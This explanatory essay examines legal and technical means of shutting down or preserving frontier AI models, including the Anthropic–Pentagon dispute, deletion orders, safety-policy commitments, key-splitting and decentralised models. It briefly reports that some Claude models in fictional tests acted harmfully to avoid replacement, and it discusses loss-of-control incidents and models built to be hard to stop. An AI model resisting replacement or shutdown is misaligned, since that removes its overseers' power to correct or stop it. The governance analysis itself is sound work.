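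A regulator can partly close this gap by making A contact the other holders. Rite Aid had to tell outside companies to delete any of its images, or models made from those images, that they had received. A could send the same instruction to C and the escrow agent, but they might have a contractual right to refuse. Naming every holder in the order would be safer, but it requires a legal ground against each of them. A copyright owner has that ground if each copy infringes. The FTC has a ground against B if B helped collect the unlawful data, but it might have none against an escrow agent that only stored a file.

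### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments may also want a model to keep running, or to run on terms its developer rejects. The Department of War and Anthropic disagreed about such terms. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but offered to help the department move to another supplier.

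Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treats an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting as undisputed.

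The government carried out only the first threat. Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The published record contains no order under the Defense Production Act.

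Two courts then reached different results because the department had used two statutes. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It said the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a danger to it. Axios expected an appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

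On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two judges found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk, and one dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

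Neither court decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude. The California judge accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and the Washington ruling allowed it to exclude Anthropic. A developer that refuses a government's terms can therefore lose business from the government and some of its contractors.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

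Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the powers that the president could use against an AI company under the 1950 Act. The government can require a company to fill defence orders before other customers' orders, and regularly does. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

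Under the regulations, a company can normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise, so much depends on whether the company already supplies what the government is asking for. The government could argue that Claude without contractual restrictions is the same product on different terms, since the weights do not change. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

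An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because the result would look like a new product. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. The government relied on a more general statute in that case, so its case under the Defense Production Act would be stronger. But a developer could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

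If A was still selling access to its model, the government could probably demand priority service. If A had withdrawn the model, it could argue that it was no longer a supplier. The government would reply that the weights still exist and that A can easily switch the model back on, which is a good argument if A withdrew the model only last week. After deletion there would be nothing left to supply, and compelling A to train a replacement would raise the same problem as forced retraining. A government that wanted the model would therefore try to prevent the deletion.

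A demand for the weights would be more contentious than a demand for access, since closed labs do not sell them. The government might instead take a copy and pay for it. The Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property, and the Supreme Court has applied that rule to trade secrets. But the president needs a legal basis to take property. In *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

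If A obeyed a valid order, the Act would protect it from owing B or C damages for any contract the order forced it to break. The government may not need to win in court, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour, as Rozenshtein points out. When he wrote in February, Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026, so any order after that would depend on a further extension.

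### If A must delete its copy and B's is abroad

Suppose the FTC finds that the labs trained their model on illegally collected data, and Lab A agrees to an order to delete the model. Lab B keeps its copy on a server in Ireland and is not a party to the order.

A has to delete its copy even if its contract with B or its loan from L forbids this. Contract law often excuses a company for breaking a promise when a government order requires it to, but may not if the company's own wrongdoing led to the order. L could still demand early repayment if the loan agreement treats the loss of the collateral as a default, whatever the cause. If A filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stay would not normally protect it from the order.

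B's copy survives, but B's location matters more than the server's. B is an American company, so the FTC and the federal courts have authority over it. If B took part in the illegal data collection, the FTC can bring a case against it too, and a judge can order B to delete the file in Ireland. The order would apply to B's conduct, and B's engineers could carry it out from California. If B refused, the judge could fine it or hold its managers in contempt.

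The FTC would have a much harder time if B were an Irish company with no staff or assets in the United States. The FTC Act covers some foreign conduct that foreseeably injures Americans, so the agency might win a case against B. But courts generally do not enforce another country's regulatory orders, so the FTC would probably have to persuade an Irish or EU regulator to act under its own law. An Irish judge might also have ordered B to keep the weights as evidence.

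A dispute over Google's search results shows how such a conflict can end. A Canadian company, Equustek, accused a former distributor of selling products based on its trade secrets. Google was not a party to the lawsuit, but in 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring it to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Similarly, an American deletion order could be valid in the United States but have no effect on a copy in Ireland.

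Export controls might limit what B does with its copy in the meantime. A letter to B like the one about Fable 5 could forbid it to move the weights out of Ireland or give them to another company there. B could still store the file, and A would no longer have a copy to use in studying the danger.

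## What AI developers have promised about stopping and preserving models

Governments have rarely ordered a developer to shut down a model, so developers usually follow their own policies in deciding when to stop one. Leading developers have promised to stop in some circumstances, and Anthropic has also promised to preserve its models' weights. A developer that has made both promises may be unable to keep both.

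### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for severe risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitments are voluntary and do not mention deleting weights. It is unclear whether "deploy" includes continuing to offer a model that is already public.

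The companies were to fill in the details themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of 12 published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The table uses the halting terms METR quotes for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Document | Training | Release | Withdrawing a model in use | Deletion |
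|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it cannot secure the weights |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Only in certain competitive situations | Only in the same situations | No specific duty | No |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Yes, at the "Critical" level | Yes, from the "High" level | No specific duty | No |
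| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Only if the risk is acceptable | Only after internal approval | No specific duty | No |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, where it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The chief executive or a chosen delegate makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk, but OpenAI's safety committee can still halt a release.

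Google DeepMind releases a model with a listed dangerous capability only after an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research needs the same approval. Google DeepMind can also treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, so weak security elsewhere could lower its standard.

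These frameworks are most specific about decisions that come before a release, but A discovered its model's dangerous capability later, after licensee C had a contract to use it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found a related gap in the frameworks, which set no clear thresholds for when an AI system that has escaped its developer's control should trigger an emergency response.

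### How Anthropic changed its promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further than the others. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, even temporarily, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected to need these measures rarely because it could first try milder ones, such as moving the weights to an isolated network.

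In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, commits the company to delay development and deployment in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
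- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If A had adopted this policy, its discovery would probably not oblige it to withdraw the model, because a model can help someone build a biological weapon without being able to replace a research staff. To guard against biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain filters, access controls and security. Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to prepare and rehearse procedures for restricting access in an emergency. Version 3.4 has no such commitment, though Anthropic may keep the procedures elsewhere.

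Anthropic says it made the change because one developer cannot make the industry safe by pausing alone. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

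This argument is stronger for training than for withdrawal. A lab that stops training may fall behind, but a lab that withdraws one dangerous model can keep studying it and build a safer one. The new promise is also least likely to apply in a close race between careless developers, when a pause might matter most. Any of them could give the same reason for continuing. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

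Anthropic could always revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this gives outsiders no commitment to enforce.

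The new policy adds one check. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report that sets out the reasoning. The trust cannot normally veto individual decisions, so this adds to its power. The policy does not specify what happens to a model already in use if the trust refuses.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

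In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

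OpenAI then released the model publicly as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, stricter isolation during development, and encryption of the weights saved during training.

The framework clearly influenced OpenAI, which delayed a valuable product because of a threshold it had set for itself. But OpenAI paused only some of the work, whereas the framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI also writes that standard and decides when it has met it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Astra had no public users yet, so the episode does not show whether OpenAI would withdraw a model that customers already depended on.

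### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The commitment also covers models the company puts to significant internal use from then on. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and mentions such a commitment only for Anthropic.

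Anthropic gave four reasons for wanting to reduce the harm done by retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved harmfully to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes this will be less likely if retirement is less final. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

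Haggstrom thinks these reasons together make a considerable case, but he rejects the one about harmful behaviour. He argues that if a developer has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a model, it should not have built and deployed that model.

Anthropic also interviews each model it retires and records any preferences the model has about future models, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use the model and that developers can request access. Anthropic has not promised continued access to other models.

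Opus 3 is therefore still available, although it is "retired". Anthropic's general commitment is much narrower, and the company could meet it by storing one copy of each model without letting anyone outside the company use it.

The promised minimum preservation period ends when the company does. The promise might fail sooner, because it does not normally bind a bankruptcy estate or a buyer of the weights. Creditors would want to protect a model that someone might buy, so old models with no market value are more at risk, even though storing a model the size of Kimi K3 for a century would cost only about $50,000.

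### Whether a lab can keep both promises

From November 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic was committed both to preserving the weights of its released models and, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to deleting weights it could not secure. Anthropic did not explain in its preservation announcement which promise would prevail. It later removed the conflict by dropping the deletion clause. Haggstrom would have let deletion prevail, and thinks Anthropic should not have made the preservation promise.

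Sealing a model satisfies a promise to preserve it, because the weights survive. It may also satisfy a duty to delete, depending on the reason for the duty. Sealing prevents misuse by users, but it prevents theft only if the storage is secure. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would likewise delete weights only after failing to protect them in other ways. If a court or regulator has ordered deletion, sealing does not comply, and A could not use its earlier promise as an excuse.

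Sealing a model's weights also serves only some of Anthropic's reasons for preserving them. Nobody may run a sealed model, so users get no benefit from it and researchers cannot test it.

If A had made the same promise as Anthropic, B could use it to embarrass A, but could enforce it only if their contract included it. A could avoid the conflict by promising to preserve weights unless an independent expert finds that nobody can store them safely. It could also test models before releasing them or using them widely, when it could still delete them without breaking the promise.

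### How much notice customers get

Developers promise customers notice before withdrawing a model. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google publishes the earliest date on which it might retire a model and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

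Many customers do not switch models in time. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model, and matched 3,933 of them to models already shut down. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. One dog-breed identification app had started answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements. When OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, about 13% of replacements came late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's retirements. Kim estimates that doubling the notice period is associated with roughly 60% lower odds of a late change. The true effect may be smaller, because customers had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which gave them more reason to plan. Kim's search terms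 also included an error message that developers tend to see only after a model has been retired, which could have inflated the share of late changes.

A long notice period makes a dangerous model harder to stop. If A had promised C six months' notice with no exception for safety, A would have to keep running the model until the notice ran out or break its promise.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

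GPT-4o's users pressed its developer to keep the model running. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. People described habits and relationships they had formed with the model, and many doubted that its successors could adequately replace it. The sample leaves out users who welcomed the change or did not care enough to post.

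The campaign led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users needed more time and preferred the model's conversational style, but it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Even while GPT-4o was back, users did not always get the model they had chosen, because OpenAI could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different one.

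OpenAI also had a safety argument for moving people off GPT-4o. It described a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. A developer may worry most about the users who are most determined to keep a model.

The protest worked while OpenAI was willing to keep serving the model, but it gave users no right to continued service. Terms for consumer services usually let the provider discontinue features, and a subscriber who sued would probably get a refund at most. EU law gives consumers somewhat more protection. If a provider's change to a digital service significantly harms a consumer's use of it, the consumer can generally end the contract without charge, unless the provider lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. This gives providers some reason to keep an old model available but does not require them to.

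### Who can enforce the promises

A customer's best claim is under a signed contract. If C's contract includes a notice period and A withdraws the model early, C can sue for its losses. A published policy is much harder to enforce. American courts sometimes enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract, but A would argue that nobody should rely on a policy it had reserved the right to change. Anthropic describes its own policy as a "living document".

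The FTC can treat a company's promise as deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that affects their choices. A would be at risk if it never meant to keep its promise, or if it stopped keeping it without changing the policy. If A openly changed the policy first, the FTC would have a weaker case.

Openly changing a policy does not always fully protect a company from legal action. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for applying a new privacy policy to information it had collected under the old one. The company settled. Customers who bought a long subscription because A promised to preserve a model might make a similar complaint, but this would stretch the precedent.

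California's SB 53 goes further by making some promises to stop legally binding. Under the text that METR quotes, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If A's framework commits it to withdraw a dangerous model, breaking that commitment violates the statute. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. B, C and members of the public cannot sue under this provision, and it does not mention orders to withdraw a model.

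A developer can also limit what it commits to under the statute. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy would not necessarily violate the duty to comply with its SB 53 framework. SB 53 still prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A promise to preserve old models for users or researchers probably falls outside the statute.

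If A goes bankrupt, SB 53 could strengthen A's promise to stop, because a bankruptcy estate must obey state law but doesn't have to follow a voluntary policy. If the promise is in the framework SB 53 requires, the estate would have to follow it or publish a revised framework with reasons, and creditors would press for the revision.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which covers models already in use. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and to withdraw or recall it where necessary. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, so the European Commission could treat a serious breach as evidence that a developer had broken the Act.

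## Agreements and key-sharing that settle the question in advance

A developer can revise its safety policy, and a bankrupt lab can often get out of a contract. A shutdown rule is harder to escape if the parties build it into the ownership of the weights, or into control of the decryption keys, before anyone discovers a danger. Lawyers developed most of the ownership arrangements for ordinary business and property deals, and no lab appears to have publicly used one to hold a frontier model's weights.

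### A company that owns only the weights

A and B could transfer the weights to a new company, W, which borrows no money and does nothing except own the weights and license them back to the labs. If A later goes bankrupt, its estate contains an interest in W and a licence, but not the weights. Lenders call a company like W "bankruptcy remote". W has to operate separately from the labs in practice, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes pool the assets of related companies that ignored the boundaries between them.

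Property lenders often require such a company to have an independent director or manager, who must consent before it can file for bankruptcy. *In re 301 W North Avenue, LLC* (2025), decided by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois, concerned an apartment owner that had borrowed $26 million on those terms. It defaulted and filed without asking its independent manager, who held similar posts at more than 500 companies. The judge dismissed the case and upheld the manager's right to block a filing, because the company's agreement required her to consider the interests of the company and its creditors, not just the lender's. He did not bar the company from filing again, and Bondoro's *Filing Alert* reports that it did so on 5 April.

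Owners can also replace a director who might say no. Jones Day's *Chapter 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) describes how a property group, General Growth, did this shortly before its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2009. The court found no bad faith, even though the subsidiaries had strong cash flows and had not defaulted.

For W, a veto over running the model matters more than a veto over bankruptcy. Delaware lets the founders of a limited liability company rewrite its managers' duties. W's agreement could require the independent manager to put public safety first when deciding whether the model may run, but to follow ordinary duties to W and its creditors when voting on bankruptcy. A and B could still amend the agreement together unless it also required someone else's consent. The manager also couldn't stop W's creditors, who might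 include people the model had injured, from petitioning to put W into bankruptcy.

### A special share with a veto

To stop the labs from rewriting the rules, W could issue a special share, often called a golden share, whose holder must approve certain decisions. The British government kept such shares in some companies it privatised, including Rolls-Royce. A safety institute with a special share in W could veto running the model, selling the weights or changing W's agreement.

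American courts disagree about whether a shareholder can also veto a bankruptcy filing. In *Intervention Energy* (2016), a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to let a lender do so because, Gibson Dunn notes, the lender had contracted for one share solely to control any filing. In *Franchise Services* (2018), the Fifth Circuit upheld the veto of a shareholder that had made a genuine investment, even though one of the company's creditors controlled that shareholder. The court declined to rule on golden shares in general, as Cody and Douglas point out in *Fifth Circuit Rules That Corporate Charter Provision Requiring Shareholder Consent* (2018). In 2020, another Delaware judge declined to follow the Fifth Circuit's decision and struck down a veto held by investors who were not creditors.

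A safety institute that had paid nothing for its share would resemble the lender in *Intervention Energy* more than the investor in *Franchise Services*. If W did go bankrupt, the institute might also lose its say in how the model is run, because a trustee could replace W's managers and a court-approved reorganisation plan could cancel the share.

### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

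The labs could instead transfer the weights to a trustee. This trust would own the weights, unlike Anthropic's, which elects directors. Most private trusts benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustee breaks the terms. Delaware also allows trusts that have only a purpose, even one that isn't charitable. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the trustee may apply the property only to its intended use, and an "enforcer" named in the trust document can go to court to uphold the terms.

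The trust's purpose could be to make the model available while it is safe, and to seal or delete it if a named evaluator finds it unsafe. The trust document should expressly permit deletion. Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) allows changes to a trust's purpose only through set legal routes. One is an out-of-court agreement, which requires the consent of every serving enforcer unless the trust document provides otherwise. B could therefore change the purpose more easily if the only enforcer depended on B for work.

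If A transferred its share while solvent and for fair value, the weights should stay out of A's bankruptcy estate. An ordinary trust cannot file for bankruptcy, but the Bankruptcy Code does cover "business trusts", so the labs, rather than the trustee, should sell access to the model. In England, courts generally reject a non-charitable trust that has no beneficiary.

### A lender's consent and a wind-down plan

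L could agree in its loan contract that A may seal or delete the model if an independent evaluator finds a severe danger. Doing so would not put A in default, and anyone who bought the loan from L would take it on the same terms. L would want payment for the risk. If it expected a 2% chance each year of a shutdown that cost it $100 million, it might charge an extra $2 million a year, or two-thirds of a percentage point on the $300 million loan.

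L's consent does not bind A's other creditors, and a bankrupt A would still need a judge's permission to delete a valuable model. L might also try to withdraw its consent. In 2000, a bankruptcy judge in Chicago refused to enforce an agreement in which one creditor had given another the right to cast its vote on a reorganisation plan, though other courts have enforced such agreements. Even if L could still object, its earlier consent would weaken its objection.

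A lab could also prepare a wind-down plan. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for closing or reorganising them in an orderly way if they fail. Regulators can impose stricter requirements on a bank whose plan is not credible. A lab's plan would list every copy of the weights, name the staff who can seal each one, and explain how customers will move to another model. The lab should also set aside money in a separate trust for guarding the weights.

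By law, living wills do not bind a bankruptcy court, and a lab's voluntary plan would not either. The plan would still help a trustee who had to find and secure the copies of the weights within days.

| Device | Whom it binds | Who could undo it | Does it survive bankruptcy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that owns only the weights | The company and its licensees | Its owners, unless someone else must consent | Usually, if a lab fails; much less certain if the company does |
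| Special share | The company and its managers | The holder, by agreeing to give it up, or a bankruptcy court | Uncertain |
| Purpose trust | The trustee | The enforcers and others whose consent the law requires, or a court | Usually, if the labs were solvent and received fair value |
| Lender's consent | The lender and later holders of the loan | The lender and borrower together | Partly, since other creditors can still object |
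| Wind-down plan | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The developer | Only as guidance |

### Splitting the key

Agreements determine who has the right to run a model, but the owners can also use encryption to control who is able to run it. They encrypt the weights and split the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* shares are enough to rebuild the key and fewer reveal nothing about it. In *An international project to develop AGI*, the research organisation Forethought suggests using a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

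When *k* is 2, the method uses a line on a graph. Suppose the secret is 7. The owners pick a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7, but countless lines pass through a single point. For a larger *k*, the owners use a curve that takes *k* points to fix. Real systems also use special arithmetic with very large numbers.

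If *k* of *n* holders must agree to run the model, any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing, since only *k* − 1 shares would remain.

| Holders (*n*) | Needed to run the model (*k*) | Enough to stop it | Shares the owners can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

When each owner holds one share of the key, the number of owners needed to stop the model is always one more than the number of shares that can be lost before the model can no longer run. If there are five owners and all five must agree to run the model, any one of them can stop it, but losing a single share makes it permanently unusable.

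Destroying a share has the same effect as losing it, so if running the model takes four of the five shares, any two holders can also effectively delete it by destroying theirs. B would object to that. The owners could keep a backup of each share in a vault, but then whoever controlled the vault could run the model without the holders.

The owners could choose the opposite rule, under which the model runs unless a majority votes to stop it. With five holders, three would have to vote for a shutdown. If the key is instead split so that three of the five must supply their shares to run the model, it also takes three refusals to stop it, but the two rules differ when someone does not respond. Suppose two holders want to run the model, two want to stop it, and the fifth is unreachable. With the split key, the model stops because only two holders supply shares, while under the voting rule it keeps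 running because only two vote to stop it.

Holders can also have unequal numbers of key shares. A could hold three and B two, matching their 60–40 ownership. If running the model takes three shares, A can run it alone, so B cannot stop it. If it takes four, A and B must both contribute shares, so either lab can stop the model.

### Plain copies and protected hardware

Splitting the key achieves nothing if someone has an unencrypted copy of the weights. Running a model usually creates one, because the chips calculate with the decrypted weights, and whoever operates the machine can normally copy them from its memory.

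Some newer chips reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and proving which software they are running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can run them. Nobody could use the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body, or from several parties acting together. A and B could also require fresh approval for the chips every day, so that a refusal would stop the model within a day.

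This protection is weakest against whoever owns the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which defeated the protections on current server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which B would have in its own data centre.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose building the control into the model file instead. Anyone could download the file, but each request would need a permission code from the owner to get a useful answer. If this worked, the owner could shut down even C's own copy by issuing no more codes. The scheme depends on the check being impossible to remove cheaply, which Cheng and colleagues require of any secure version.

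### Models that nobody holds in full

A group can also split up the model. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes models that many people train together over the internet, each supplying computing power in return for part-ownership. Each participant holds only some of the model's layers, and nobody may ever assemble the whole, because anyone with all the weights could sell access more cheaply and leave the other owners' stakes worth little.

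Long's company, Pluralis, has since developed a way to stop participants from collecting the pieces one at a time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), neighbouring participants repeatedly change their weights in ways that cancel out. In a simplified version, one participant doubles the numbers it passes on and the next halves them. The model's answers stay the same, but a piece copied today will not work with one copied last week. The actual method multiplies the weights by a random matrix on one side and its inverse on the other.

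They tested this on two models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, both thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. Even 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the models' performance, and making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3%. Attackers who stitched together mismatched pieces and retrained the result needed at least 60% as much training text as training from scratch would require.

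Such a model is hard to steal, but it is also hard to stop. It keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to support it, and they lose income if they leave. Long calls this the "No-Off problem" and considers it the main long-term risk of the approach.

Suppose a network divides a model into ten stages, and 50 participants hold one stage each, with five copies of every stage. Forty participants could leave without stopping the model if the remaining ten held one copy of each stage. Five could stop it by leaving, but only if they held all the copies of one stage. In Pluralis's design, the network assigns stages at random and does not tell participants which one they have. The network keeps spare copies because any participant could stop the model by leaving if there were only one copy of each stage.

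Long suggests that outsiders might stop a dangerous training run by joining it and contributing bad updates. This works only if the network checks just a sample of the updates, and it would not stop a model that had finished training. Long thinks that if better checks ruled out this attack, people might have to physically disrupt the communications network. A court could order participants to leave, but it would have to identify them and have authority over enough of them.

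Long still argues that collective training reduces risk overall because the data and methods are public, no single company controls the model, and nobody can secretly remove its safeguards, since changes need the participants' agreement. Public methods help outsiders look for problems, but they don't reveal everything a model can do, and A discovered its model's dangerous capability only later. Requiring agreement also makes it harder to add a safeguard or shut the model down. A network could include a stop rule from the start, such as software that shuts down unless named key-holders renew their approval each day, but participants who wanted to keep earning might remove it.

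### Models that several countries own

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, and they urge mid-sized countries to act together. Joint ownership could give these countries a say in how a leading model behaves and when it is shut down. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that countries in a joint project may want to hold the weights themselves. If each country received an unencrypted copy, no country could shut the model down alone.

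Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them (six) would have to agree to decrypt the model, so any four could block decryption. The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If one leader could act alone, a single country could stop the model, although it would need three others to prevent decryption.

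The voting rules are less clear about shutdown. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought does not list withdrawing a model as a major decision, so the United States could presumably order or reject a withdrawal by itself.

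Forethought's draft treaty also leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree. The eight founders other than the United States would together hold only 15% of the equity. If the nine founders were the only voters, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, about 78%, and could pass a major decision alone. The other countries would then have to rely on their key shares and kill switches.

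Forethought's model for the project is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On some questions, including budgets and launches, the United States needed only another 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

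This shows that a powerful country may accept limits on its control, but the limits later changed. A new agreement capped the American share at 40% in 1973, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The private company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in 2020. A treaty that lets governments stop a model would need to specify what happens to that power if they later sell the project.

Intelsat also gave its members free access to its technical information. A reply in a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests giving members of an AI project encrypted pieces of the weights instead.

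Forethought argues that shared control makes it harder for one country to use advanced AI to dominate the others. A project well ahead of its rivals could also pause with less risk of being overtaken. But involving more governments slows decisions and creates more places from which someone could steal the weights. Forethought has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems safe.

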